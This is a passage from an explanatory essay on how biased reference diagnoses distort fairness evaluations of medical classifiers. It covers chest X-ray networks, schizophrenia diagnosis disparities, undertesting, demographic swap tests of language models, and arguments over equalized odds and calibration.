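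Wrong disease labels matter more for this dispute than wrong "no finding" labels. The rate of missed disease includes only patients whose records list them as ill. If some of those patients are actually healthy, a network that labels them "no finding" is right, but the evaluation counts a missed disease. If such errors were more common for women or Black patients, the network would appear to miss disease more often in those groups even if it did not. Zhang and colleagues checked only "no finding" labels, and the 2025 sample was too small to compare groups.

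*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) examined disagreement between radiologists on Stanford images and found it generally low and similar across groups, with the largest differences by age. The paper concludes that label noise is probably not a major cause of the gaps. But low disagreement does not rule out shared errors, because radiologists who all overlook the same sign of disease will still agree with one another.

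Even the "no finding" label depends on whether annotators look at the X-rays or read the reports. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), four annotators labelled the same set of about 650 X-rays. The two who looked at the images gave 91 and 129 of them the "no finding" label, while the two who read the reports gave it to 16 and 20. A difference in the prevalence of "no finding" between patient groups could therefore partly reflect how radiologists write about each group.

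### Gaps that change between hospitals

The choice of threshold can't explain every gap in performance. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) compared classifier performance on men and women using the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold, and still found differences. They tested whether breast tissue was hiding parts of the lungs. If it was, networks should do worse on women in every hospital, and cropping the breasts out of the image should help.

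For pneumothorax, networks trained and tested on NIH images did better on men, even when all the training images came from women, but on Stanford images they did better on women. Removing the lower two fifths of each image lowered performance slightly for both sexes, and the gap between them remained.

The team then tested each hospital's pneumothorax network on the other hospital's images. Large gaps between men and women appeared only on the NIH test images, regardless of which hospital's images the network was trained on. Something about the NIH images or their labels must therefore contribute to the gap. Weng and colleagues suspected label errors, among other causes. For example, a text-mining program may label "no change from previous" as "no finding" even if the previous X-ray showed disease.

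Rafferty and Rajan's Stanford network had an area under the ROC curve, averaged over six labels, of 0.88 for patients aged 40 to 64 but only 0.60 for those under 40. Young people may therefore be at a disadvantage that changing the threshold would not remove. But the evidence is mixed, because the Boston networks of Zhang and colleagues separated "no finding" from disease least well in older patients.

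### A vision-language model and three radiologists

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of classifier, CheXzero, in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. CheXzero, now several years old, learned without disease labels by matching X-rays from Boston with their written reports. It diagnoses an X-ray by comparing the image with sentences such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia".

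On the Boston images, CheXzero repeated the earlier pattern. It missed more disease in women, in Black patients and in people aged 18 to 40, and groups with more missed disease had fewer healthy patients labelled ill. The rate of missed disease differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80. CheXzero learned from radiologists' reports, so errors in the automatic labels can't have entered it through training, although the reports could contain the radiologists' oversights. The evaluation on the Boston images still used automatic labels, and Yang and colleagues found significant differences in prevalence between the groups.

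A comparison of CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 Stanford images does not rely on the automatic labels, because other radiologists supplied the reference diagnoses. CheXzero was about as accurate as the three radiologists, or better, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.92 to 0.94 for three findings. But the share of cases it missed varied more between groups than the radiologists' average share did. This was true for sex, age and race, and for Black women compared with White men.

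This is the best evidence so far that such gaps don't come only from differences between the groups' patients, since the model and the radiologists were tested on the same patients. One possible reason is that the model uses clues that the radiologists don't. On 480 other images, a simple classifier using CheXzero's internal activations could identify patients' sex (area under the curve 0.92), whether they were aged 18 to 40 (0.94) and whether they were Black (0.78). Three radiologists could often identify sex, but were much worse at age and barely better than chance at race. CheXzero could therefore be adjusting its scores to the prevalence of disease in each group.

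The published p-values, as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶, make the size of the difference look much more certain than it is. They probably come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same 666 images. If so, drawing more resamples would make the p-values even smaller without adding any patients. If the test set resembled the full Stanford dataset, it included only about 36 images of Black patients, including about 15 of Black women. Only images of patients with the disease in question count towards the rate of missed cases.

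Small numbers also affect the results from PadChest, a Spanish dataset in which Yang and colleagues examined 48 findings. Miss rates differed by over 5 percentage points between men and women for 31 findings, and by over 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 for 45 findings. For a breathing tube in the neck, the model missed every case in one age group and none in the other, a 100-point gap that probably comes from a handful of images.

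### Predictions and deciding evidence

Recent work has moved toward comparing similar patients. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) attributes the gaps to the shared threshold and compares groups within one hospital, one X-ray view and one age band. It also describes two earlier attempts to separate the causes. Glocker and colleagues resampled test sets to make racial groups more alike in size, age and disease, which reduced some differences in error rates. Lotter reduced a racial gap in missed disease by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view, without using race. The view matters because patients too ill to stand usually have their X-ray taken from the front, in bed.

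Each explanation makes predictions that the others don't:

| Explanation for more missed disease in a group | What should follow | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Disease is less common in the group, and everyone gets the same threshold | The gap disappears if "no finding" is equally common in every group during training | Networks retrained on such data |
| The group has a different mix of ages, X-ray views or diseases | The gap disappears between patients who are alike in these respects | Matched comparisons within one hospital |
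| Doctors or labelling programs overlook disease in the group | More of the patients recorded as healthy turn out to be ill | CT scans, later diagnoses or new readings, compared by group |
| The network recognises disease less well in the group | The area under the ROC curve is lower, even with matched patients and accurate labels | A large test set with expert labels |

Several of these explanations may be true at once, and they may differ for age, sex and race. Prevalence is clearly part of the explanation for age. For race, the Boston results are consistent with a shared threshold, but also with biased records.

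The public datasets are poorly suited to settling the question. The Boston dataset records race and insurance, but its labels come from a program. VinDr, a Vietnamese dataset, has labels from radiologists but no data on race or insurance, as *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) points out. The Stanford test set has expert labels and records race, but it contains only 666 images. A study would need about 680 ill patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 10% and 15%.

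## When the reference diagnosis is itself biased

Errors in medical records can make a classifier's correct diagnoses look like mistakes, as in the chest X-ray dispute. They can also make the classifier seem to over-predict a disease when it does not.

Suppose 100 of a group's 1,000 patients have a disease (10%), but clinicians recorded it in only 70 of them (7% of the group). The table compares two classifiers' predictions with those records. One classifier is perfect, and the other copies the clinicians' diagnoses, including the cases they missed.

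| | Perfect classifier | Copy of the clinicians |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients labelled with the disease | 100 | 70 |
| Apparent false positives | 30 | 0 |
| Predicted/recorded | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 70% | 100% |
| True sensitivity | 100% | 70% |

When compared with the records, the perfect classifier appears to over-predict the disease by 43%, and the copy appears to make no errors. All 30 of the perfect classifier's apparent errors are false positives, so the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.000000002. A larger sample would make the false conclusion look even more certain.

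Biased reference diagnoses also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose a second group also has a prevalence of 10%, but clinicians recorded every case. The perfect classifier's apparent false positive rate is 3.2% in the first group and zero in the second, so the classifier appears to violate equalized odds. The copy shows no errors in either group, although it misses 30 sick patients in the first.

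### Schizophrenia diagnoses in Black patients

Diagnostic records can be biased when clinicians interpret similar symptoms differently in different patients. Schizophrenia in the United States is a well-studied example. *Meta-analysis of Black vs. White racial disparity in schizophrenia diagnosis* (Olbert, Nagendra and Buck, 2018) found that Black people were about 2.4 times as likely as White people to receive the diagnosis, according to *The weaponization of medicine*, an article on psychosis care for Black patients.

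That difference alone doesn't show that any diagnosis is wrong. Strakowski, Keck and colleagues (2003), in *Ethnicity and Diagnosis in Patients With Affective Disorders*, looked for errors by hiding patients' race from the experts who supplied the reference diagnoses. They recruited 195 Black and White patients with psychotic symptoms, such as delusions or hallucinations, at a Cincinnati hospital. Each patient received one diagnosis from a hospital psychiatrist and another from a researcher who conducted a structured interview. The team removed every reference to race from the interview transcripts and medical records, and edited the patients' speech to sound like a Midwestern newscaster's. Two psychiatrists used the edited documents to agree on a reference diagnosis for each patient. When asked to guess the patients' race, they did no better than chance.

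These experts diagnosed 79 patients with a mood disorder, usually bipolar disorder. The table shows how many of the 79 were given a different diagnosis by people who knew the patients' race. Schizoaffective disorder combines features of schizophrenia and a mood disorder.

| | 17 Black men | 62 other patients |
|---|---:|---:|
| Schizophrenia spectrum, hospital psychiatrist | 4 (24%) | 3 (5%) |
| Schizophrenia spectrum, structured interview | 5 (29%) | 4 (6%) |
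| Schizophrenia spectrum or schizoaffective, hospital psychiatrist | 8 (47%) | 9 (15%) |
| Schizophrenia spectrum or schizoaffective, structured interview | 8 (47%) | 8 (13%) |

The structured interviews skewed in the same direction as the hospital's diagnoses. This matters for AI evaluations because researchers often use such interviews as a high-quality reference, as Zhu and colleagues did when they tested language models on depression and PTSD.

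Strakowski and colleagues had expected the Black men to report more of the hallucinations and delusions traditionally associated with schizophrenia, but these symptoms did not explain the difference in diagnoses. A later look at the data suggested that interviewers more often judged Black men to have had psychosis without significant mood symptoms, which suggests schizophrenia. Trust may also play a part. *Interviewer-Perceived Honesty as a Mediator of Racial Disparities* (2012) found that the racial gap in diagnoses shrank substantially after adjusting for how honest the interviewers thought each patient was.

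The Cincinnati evidence comes from only 17 Black men at one hospital. It covers only one row of the confusion matrix, the patients whom the experts diagnosed with a mood disorder, so it can't show how often clinicians made the opposite mistake. The experts also never met the patients, so they may have missed something obvious in person. Strakowski and colleagues reply that the psychiatrists and the interviewers often gave the schizophrenia label to different men, which would be surprising if those men had the disorder.

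Larger studies have found similar results. Gara, Vega and colleagues (2012), in *Influence of Patient Race and Ethnicity on Clinical Assessment*, studied 610 patients at six medical centres and again hid race from the experts. After adjustment for the experts' mood diagnoses and other differences, the odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis were 2.7 times as high for Black patients as for White patients (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.1). However, the Black patients also had more severe psychosis, which may explain some of the gap.

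*A Naturalistic Study of Racial Disparities in Diagnoses* (2018) used a depression questionnaire that clinics in New Jersey had to give new patients regardless of diagnosis. Among patients diagnosed with schizophrenia, 8 of 43 Black patients and 2 of 80 White patients had scores indicating at least moderately severe depression. Psychiatrists may have overlooked a mood disorder in some of the eight Black patients, but a questionnaire can't establish that.

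Misdiagnosis may not explain the whole racial difference. *Neighborhood social vulnerability and racial disparities in schizophrenia spectrum disorder prevalence* (Anglin, Olfson and colleagues, 2025) used clinicians' interviews with 4,764 adults from a national household sample rather than hospital records. The prevalence was 4.1% among Black adults and 1.2% among White adults. The difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for neighbourhood disadvantage, a possible cause of the disorder. But these were structured interviews, the method that tended to produce schizophrenia diagnoses in Cincinnati, so the survey may share some of that bias. In *Examining Ethnoracial Disparities in the Prevalence of Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), Olfson describes both a higher prevalence among Black adults and a tendency to diagnose schizophrenia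 too readily in Black patients with mood or trauma symptoms. If both exist, an auditor cannot trust the records, or correct them by assuming that the disorder is equally common in each group.

In *Intersectionality in Mental Health Care*, a tutorial for the fairness software Fairlearn, Wang, Maslej and Sikstrom trained a classifier on simulated patients with either schizophrenia or a mood disorder. It was 94% accurate, but it wrongly predicted schizophrenia for 12.6% of Black patients with a mood disorder and 4.4% of White ones. This gap is visible because the tutorial treats the diagnoses in its test set as correct. In a real hospital, the test diagnoses would probably come from the same clinicians as the training data. Black patients whom they had misdiagnosed with schizophrenia would then count as true positives, and the gap could disappear from the audit.

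### Unequal testing

Records can also omit a disease because nobody ordered the test for it. Many datasets list patients as ill only if they tested positive, so untested patients count as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) uses "disparate censorship" for any difference between groups in how often clinicians test them. "Undertesting" is the narrower case in which clinicians test one group less than another at the same level of risk.

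The 30 unrecorded patients in the opening example might never have had the test. A classifier trained on those records would learn to predict low risk for people like them. If doctors then used it to decide whom to test, they would test even fewer such people, and the next set of records would omit more cases.

Chang and colleagues worked out when undertesting makes a classifier rank one group's patients less accurately than another's, and checked the results in simulations where they knew who was really ill.

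- If the groups were alike in their features and in how those features related to disease, undertesting one of them created no gap. The classifier couldn't tell the groups apart, so it made the same errors in both.
- If one group was at higher risk, undertesting that group created a gap, which grew as clinicians missed more cases.
- Undertesting the lower-risk group had little effect. The difference in the area under the ROC curve stayed at or below 0.01 even when the records omitted nearly all of that group's cases, because most cases were in the other group.
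- If the signs of disease differed between groups, a gap could appear even when the groups had the same mix of features. Heart attacks, for instance, may present differently in women and men, and a testing rule based on men's symptoms would miss more of the women.

A small gap in ranking is only partly reassuring, because a classifier can rank patients equally well in both groups and still under-predict the disease. Each unrecorded case lowers the risk it learns to assign.

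Chang and colleagues also looked for unequal testing in a Boston hospital's records, which cover about 338,000 admissions of White patients and 80,000 of Black patients. For seven of nine common tests, including blood cultures and chest X-rays, Black patients were significantly less likely to receive the test. This difference is disparate censorship, but it doesn't prove undertesting, because the two groups may have come to hospital with different illnesses.

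### Health costs in place of health needs

Sometimes the reference measures something other than illness. The best-known case comes from a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues, which Wang, Maslej and Sikstrom summarise in their tutorial. The study used data on about 50,000 people in primary care to examine an algorithm that selected patients for extra follow-up. The algorithm used total spending on health care as a stand-in for how ill each person was. It underestimated how ill Black patients were, and so gave them lower priority than equally ill White patients. Poverty may be one reason, since people who can't afford care spend less on it however ill they are, and distrust of the health system may be another.

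Suppose two people have the same illnesses, but one person's care costs $10,000 a year and the other's costs $7,000. An algorithm that predicts both amounts exactly makes no error against its reference, yet it ranks the second person as healthier. More spending data would not help. The developers would need a different target, such as the number of chronic illnesses, and they would need to check that target too, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded illnesses.

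### Finding or replacing the reference

Experts can re-read a sample of cases without knowing the patients' race or the original diagnosis. The sample should include cases where the classifier and the record agree, because patients whom both missed won't be among the disagreements. Experts also need the original evidence, not just a written report like the ones used to check the chest X-ray labels.

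A laboratory result depends less on a clinician's interpretation, but if doctors choose whom to test, the problem of unequal testing returns. Testing everyone, or a random sample, avoids that. Later outcomes, which the Greek triage study lacked, can also help, but someone has to diagnose a later illness, and patients with poor access to care may never get that diagnosis. Deaths, which Zhang and colleagues used in the chest X-ray dispute, avoid this problem but are a cruder measure.

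If no better reference is available, an evaluator can calculate how wrong the existing one would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose a classifier labels 100 patients as ill and the records list 70, with 60 on both lists. Suppose also that clinicians missed some cases but never recorded the disease in a healthy person.

| Cases missed by clinicians | Predicted/actual | Possible sensitivity |
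|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.43 | 86% |
| 10 | 1.25 | 75–88% |
| 30 | 1.00 | 60–90% |
| 50 | 0.83 | 50–83% |

The classifier over-predicts the disease only if clinicians missed fewer than 30 cases. Its sensitivity is less certain because it also depends on which patients they missed. If they missed 30, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 60%, if it labelled none of those patients as ill, to 90%, if it labelled all of them as ill. When comparing groups, the evaluator should repeat the calculation with a different number of missed cases for each group, because assuming the same error rate for every group would rule out the bias in question.

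### Changing one demographic word

Another kind of test needs no reference diagnosis. Researchers write a short case description, or vignette, and give a model several versions that differ only in a demographic detail such as race. If the model's answers vary more between versions than between repeated runs of the same version, the detail must have influenced them.

In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 1,152 such vignettes to ten language models, all now old, and asked for a single diagnosis for each. Half described clear cases of anorexia, and the models diagnosed nearly all of those correctly whoever the patient was. The other half were ambiguous, and the diagnoses varied with the patient's description. In these ambiguous cases, the models diagnosed depression in 25% of White patients, 62% of Black patients and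 71% of Latino patients. They diagnosed anorexia in 46% of Asian patients, 25% of White patients, 16% of Black patients and 7% of Latino patients.

The paper states that Black patients were "over 6 times more likely" than White patients to get a depression diagnosis. That figure is an odds ratio, and the diagnosis rate was 2.5 times as high. This average is also misleading, because the models never diagnosed depression in White women, in 720 answers. The rate for White men must therefore have been about 50%. The paper's more detailed analysis implies rates of roughly a third for Black men and 90% for Black women, so among men, White patients were diagnosed more often.

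A jump from 0% to about 90% is surprisingly large for a change of one word. McCalla and colleagues say the clinical text was identical within each matched pair of vignettes, but their main analysis pools all the pairs. Anyone relying on these figures should first check in the published vignettes that the text was also identical across pairs. The models also had to name exactly one diagnosis, which can turn a slight preference into a large difference in rates.

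In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested teams of language models on 120 cases from a Boston emergency department. They inserted a word for race, so that "a 47-year-old male" became "a 47-year-old Black male". Each team consisted of five copies of one model. Each copy chose an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, then revised its answer over two rounds after reading some of the others' answers. A final call to the same model combined the results into one decision. The study covered five open models, none among today's strongest, and four arrangements of who could read whose answers.

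In all 20 combinations, the teams rated the Black version of a case as more urgent on average than the White version. The average gap was only 0.02 to 0.07 of a level because most decisions were the same for both versions, but most of those that differed rated the Black version as more urgent. With Llama 3.3 70B and every copy reading all the others, the decision differed in 14 of 360 pairs, and the Black version was rated more urgent in all 14. These 14 are not fully independent, because the 360 pairs are three runs of the same 120 cases. Discussion was unlikely to remove a bias that all five copies shared.

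Telling the model in the final step to ignore race, or hiding race from it at that step, did not remove the gap either. Both changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 of a level, because race had already influenced the answers the model was combining. Asking every copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Hiding race from every copy from the start necessarily eliminated the gap, and accuracy barely changed. In real notes, though, other details might still reveal a patient's race.

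Neither study can show which of two differing answers is correct. Suppose a team chooses level 2 for the Black version of a case and level 3 for the White version. The swap gives the same result whether the patient needs level 2, in which case the team has underestimated the White patient's urgency, or level 3, in which case it has overestimated the Black patient's.

Wang, Wang and Yang compared the models' ratings for 60 of the cases with the urgency the hospital had recorded. Four of the five models came slightly closer to the record on the Black version, because the models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the hospital had. The difference in average error was at most 0.034 of a level, and the recorded urgency is itself a human judgement that race may have influenced, so this is weak evidence that the White versions got the worse answers.

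The ambiguous eating disorder vignettes may have no single right answer. McCalla and colleagues describe them as mainly consistent with anorexia, but the patient in their printed example is withdrawn, has a flat mood and denies any preoccupation with food or weight. Depression is at least as plausible for that patient, so the models may have served patients worse when they labelled them with anorexia than when they did not.

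A model can also pass a swap test and be wrong about everybody. One that answered "depression" to every vignette would show no demographic gap. A classifier that had learned from clinicians to disregard a symptom more common in one group could also pass, because the test changes the patient's stated race but not the symptom.

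## Arguments over which error asymmetries are unfair

Better reference diagnoses would show how often a classifier makes each error, but not which errors are unfair. People who accept the same confusion matrix still disagree about fairness. Some compare patients with different diseases, and some compare groups such as women and men. Others ask whether patients with the same risk get the same treatment, or how much harm the errors do.

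Not every harmful pattern of errors is unfair. In the law review article *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) distinguishes comparative fairness, which depends on how one person or group fares relative to another, from the non-comparative question of whether someone is treated as they ought to be. A classifier that misses half the cancers in every group serves everybody badly, but nobody has a comparative complaint because the miss rate is the same for every group. The positions below all concern comparative fairness.

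### Equal errors between diagnoses

Barranco-Chamorro and Carrillo-García define a "fair or unbiased" classifier as one that confuses A with B about as often as B with A. Read as a moral claim, the definition needs an argument like this:

1. Patients with disease A and patients with disease B have an equal claim to a correct diagnosis.
2. A classifier that protects both claims equally will make the two mistakes about equally often.
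3. Therefore, a classifier that makes one mistake much more often is unfair to the patients who suffer it.

Barranco-Chamorro and Carrillo-García don't make this argument themselves. Their first worked example is a satellite image that a program sorted into fallen leaves, conifers, farmland and scrub. The tests found bias in the fallen leaves and scrub classes. "Fair" here means roughly what it means for a coin, and bias is a sign that someone should adjust the method or find measurements that separate the classes better. The moral argument doesn't apply to this example because it requires people whom the bias can wrong.

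The bowel disease network labelled 26 of 51 colitis samples as Crohn's, but only 3 of 95 Crohn's samples as colitis. It is not clear that this is unfair to colitis patients as a group. The network has no access to the true diagnosis when it assigns a label, so two people with identical stool measurements get the same label whichever disease they have.

Principles of fairness usually concern traits that should make no difference. Loi and colleagues (2023) call a prediction-based decision rule unfair if a "socially salient morally arbitrary" trait gives people different prospects of benefit or harm when they are alike in the features that justify unequal outcomes. In a diagnosis, the disease is the feature that justifies different treatment. Hellman limits her argument to legally protected groups and thinks it matters most for groups with a history of mistreatment.

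But a medical condition can define a group that deserves attention. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, warn that comparisons by race or sex may overlook worse performance in, for example, people with a previous cancer diagnosis. That diagnosis is on record before the classifier runs, whereas colitis is not. Still, people with undiagnosed colitis share an interest in having it recognised, and a developer can neglect that interest when choosing a threshold. A developer who never asked what happens to colitis patients treated for Crohn's has given their interests no weight. That neglect would wrong them, and the uneven error counts would only be evidence of it.

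The premises also support equal error rates better than equal error counts, which are what McNemar's and Bowker's tests check. Colitis was the rarer disease in these samples, so with equal counts, colitis patients would have been misdiagnosed at a higher rate than Crohn's patients.

The second premise fails when one error is much worse than the other. Hellman gives the example of a mother who found a live bat in her house. Her baby almost certainly didn't have rabies, but the paediatrician recommended rabies shots because the disease is fatal without early treatment. A doctor with this policy will treat many healthy babies for each infected one, but doesn't wrong any of them.

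A defender of balance can reply that it is only the default, and that anyone who departs from it should give a reason. This weaker claim is plausible for the bowel network, since nobody has suggested that missing colitis is more acceptable than missing Crohn's. But under this claim, an asymmetry is only a reason to ask for an explanation, and some explanations will be good.

### Equal error rates between patient groups

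Comparing colitis patients with other colitis patients avoids the problem of whether a disease defines a group. The argument for equalized odds, the criterion of Hardt and colleagues, can be put as follows:

1. People with the same disease have the same claim to have it found, and people without it have the same claim to be spared a false alarm.
2. Sex, race and similar traits don't change these claims.
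3. If sensitivity or specificity differs between groups, people with the same claim have different chances of a correct result.
4. Therefore, the classifier is unfair to the people with the lower chances.

Hellman defends a related measure, the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, whereas treatment equality uses the ratio of the counts. She starts from the difference between belief and action. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit him in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one. The juror's belief is the same in both, but convicting an innocent person is a worse mistake than making an innocent person pay damages. Hellman argues that calibration concerns what a doctor should believe about a patient, while fairness is mostly about what the doctor does.

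It would plainly be discrimination if courts convicted white defendants only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, but black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not. Hellman points out that one can also describe a standard of proof by its ratio of errors, as the jurist William Blackstone did when he wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If an algorithm's ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between groups, it seems to apply a different standard to each.

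She then concedes that the ratio can mislead, because it reflects the standard only among people with the same evidence against them, and a confusion matrix pools everyone. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met, a court would produce a very different ratio without changing its standard.

Hellman therefore treats an unequal ratio as grounds for suspicion. The data may be biased, or the use of accurate data may compound a past injustice, as when a parole board keeps victims of child abuse in prison because they reoffend more often. This second worry is weaker in much of medicine, where a high-risk label usually brings a scan or a treatment. If past injustice has made a group sicker, taking account of their higher risk may help them. The worry is stronger when the label leads to patients being refused something, such as a scarce organ.

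A more direct objection to equal error rates is that they can require different decisions for patients with the same risk. Suppose two groups have prevalences of 10% and 30%, with the bell curves from the earlier threshold tables. For 90% sensitivity and specificity in both, a hospital would need a risk threshold of 10% in the first group and 30% in the second. It would then refer a patient with a 20% risk in the first group but not in the second.

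A patient who is sent home because of group membership has a strong complaint. Defenders of equal detection rates reply that people with the same illness deserve the same chance of having it found, whatever their risk scores. The disagreement is partly about whether to judge fairness from the standpoint of the doctor, who knows only the risk, or of the patient who has the disease.

### One threshold for equal risk

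Those who take the doctor's standpoint can argue like this:

1. A decision about a patient should depend on the patient's risk and on how harmful each error would be.
2. Each error is equally harmful in every group.
3. So patients with the same risk should get the same decision.
4. A single threshold on a score achieves this only if the score stands for the same risk in every group.
5. Therefore, fairness requires calibrated scores and one threshold, and any unequal error rates that result are not unfair.

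Sharad Goel and Sam Corbett-Davies defended this approach in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. Goel summarises it as "treat similarly risky people similarly" in a talk abstract printed in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*. The philosopher Robert Long, quoted in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024), regards miscalibrated scores as equivalent to inappropriate thresholds. If women with a score of 20% have a 30% risk, a 20% threshold on the score is a 30% risk threshold for them.

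Corbett-Davies and Goel also argue that formal fairness criteria can hurt the people they are meant to protect. In their example of college admissions, several popular definitions of fairness would produce a student body that is less diverse and less well prepared. One of these definitions would require the college to admit every applicant with the same probability. Their warning is about formal definitions in general, not equal error rates in particular.

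Calibration is a weak safeguard by itself. Suppose 8% of people in each of two groups have a disease, and a hospital refers everyone whose predicted risk is above 10%. A tool could accurately separate people with the disease from those without it in one group, but give everyone in the other a score of 8%. The tool would be calibrated in both groups, and the hospital would apply the same threshold to both, yet it would miss every case in the second group. Goel accepts that calibration gives little guarantee of equitable decisions, and asks for "the most statistically accurate estimates of risk that one can produce". Without that requirement, developers could use the argument to excuse collecting useful data about only one group.

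### Hedden's coins

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) gives the best-known argument that unequal error rates need not be unfair. In its example, each person in a population receives a random coin and goes at random to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses this chance as the risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

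Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with 0.6 and 10 with 0.4. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels imply, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Heads predicted | 12 | 10 |
| True positives | 9 | 6 |
| False negatives | 1 | 4 |
| False positives | 3 | 4 |
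| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| False positives per false negative | 3 | 1 |
| Average score of those who land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |

Hedden imagines an algorithm that predicts coin flips in two rooms from each coin's known bias. It satisfies only one of the eleven statistical criteria he checks, calibration within groups. Prevalence is the same in both rooms, but the errors differ because most coins in room A have biases far from 0.5, while all those in room B are close to it. The algorithm never considers the room, uses the only relevant information, and predicts as well as anything could. If it is perfectly fair, none of the ten criteria it violates can be necessary for fairness.

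Hedden acknowledges that the conclusion is limited. Rooms have no history of oppression and don't influence how coins land, and real groups with equal prevalence probably have more similar risks than the two rooms do. Violating one of the criteria might still be evidence of unfairness. The example also doesn't prove that calibration is necessary for fairness. Hedden argues separately that it is, because a miscalibrated score would have different evidential value for different groups.

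In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply that the example leaves out what makes predictions about people morally risky. We can learn a coin's bias by tossing it many times, but a 50-year-old lives the next ten years only once, so a model has to estimate their risk of dying from cancer from what happened to similar people. This conflicts with a person's claim to be treated as an individual. Other considerations can outweigh that claim, but Viganò and colleagues argue that such predictions may then have to meet extra conditions, possibly including equal error rates.

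This reply reopens the question but doesn't settle it. Hertweck (2023), in a summary of the paper, accepts that Hedden's argument is correct and disputes only its relevance to machine learning. In a second version of Hedden's argument, a calibrated algorithm predicts something like loan default, and the people it scores go at random to two rooms. Such an algorithm could have learned from other people's data, so the distinction between coins and people doesn't answer this version. But two large rooms filled at random would have nearly the same mix of risks, and so nearly the same error rates. Large gaps in error rates between real groups therefore need another explanation, which may involve unfairness.

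Diagnosis also differs from predicting a coin toss because the patient usually already has the disease or doesn't when the classifier runs, and a better test might show which. No further research could improve on the label for a toss that is still undecided. If one group's scores cluster near the threshold because researchers studied mainly the other group, its higher error rates result partly from that research focus and not only from chance.

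Hu challenges the idea that calibration gives a score the same meaning for everyone. Suppose 200 women and 200 men have a score of 20%, and 40 people in each group have the disease, so the score is calibrated for both. Half of each group smoke. Among the women, 30 of the 100 smokers and 10 of the 100 non-smokers are ill. Among the men, 20 of the smokers and 20 of the non-smokers are. A woman who smokes then has a risk of 20% if she is grouped with all the women, 25% if with all the smokers, and 30% if with the women who smoke. Philosophers call this dependence on the choice of group the reference class problem.

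Hu points out that only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every possible group, because for any other predictor one can define a group of the people it gets wrong. This weakens the claim that calibration protects each individual, but it isn't a reason to prefer equal error rates, which also depend on the choice of groups. Hu leaves open whether calibration has some other justification. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* goes further, arguing that calibration isn't necessary for fairness, because in ordinary hiring we don't think a lack of it entails unfair bias.

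### What the best possible model would do

Hedden's example is artificial, but Pfohl and colleagues reach a similar result for realistic differences between groups. They consider the best possible model, which returns the true probability of disease given its input data, and ask how its performance would vary between groups depending on what causes the groups to differ.

In two of the basic cases, the data are causes of the disease, such as smoking. In the other two, they are effects, such as symptoms or shadows on a scan. The table shows what to expect from the best model that ignores group membership.

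| How the groups differ | Equal error rates? | Calibrated in each group? |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: different risk factors, but the same risk for the same factors | No | Yes |
| Outcome shift: the same risk factors, but a different risk for the same factors | No | No |
| Label shift: the disease is more common in one group but looks the same | Yes | No |
| Presentation shift: the disease is equally common but looks different | No | No |
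| Combinations of the two shifts in either pair | No | No |

"No" means the property isn't guaranteed, though it could occur by coincidence. If the best model also uses group membership, it is calibrated in all these cases, but equal error rates aren't guaranteed in any of them.

A model can estimate risk correctly and still have very different error rates in two groups if risk factors are more common in one of them, a difference called covariate shift. Suppose a model correctly gives heavy smokers a 20% risk of a disease and everyone else a 2% risk, and a clinic refers people above 10%. In one group of 1,000, half are heavy smokers. The clinic refers those 500 and finds 100 of the group's 110 cases, a sensitivity of 91%. In another group of 1,000, only 100 are heavy smokers, and the clinic finds 20 of 38 cases, or 53%. Specificity is 55% in the first group and 92% in the second. These rates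 differ even though the clinic refers every heavy smoker and no one else in both groups.

Equal error rates are expected only under label shift, and only if the model ignores group membership. In the earlier example of two groups with prevalences of 10% and 30%, a positive result meant a 50% risk in the first group and 79% in the second. A model that can't distinguish the groups has to assign everyone who tests positive the average risk, 69%, which overstates the risk in the first group and understates it in the second.

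Pfohl and colleagues don't count equal error rates as a sign of fairness or quality, because under label shift any model that ignores the group has them, including a useless one. The exception may also be rare in practice, because when the data reveal the group, as X-rays often do, the best model behaves much as if group membership were one of its inputs.

They also don't call the best possible model fair. In their view, fairness depends on what happens to people when someone acts on a model's predictions, rather than being a property of the model, so an accurate model can still do harm or widen disparities. They also assume that accurate prediction for every group serves the goals of fairness, and that the data are representative and free of bias. Their analysis therefore can't prove that accurate scores and a single threshold are enough for fairness. It shows that people with equal claims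 to a diagnosis will often have unequal chances of getting one, even if the developers have done everything right.

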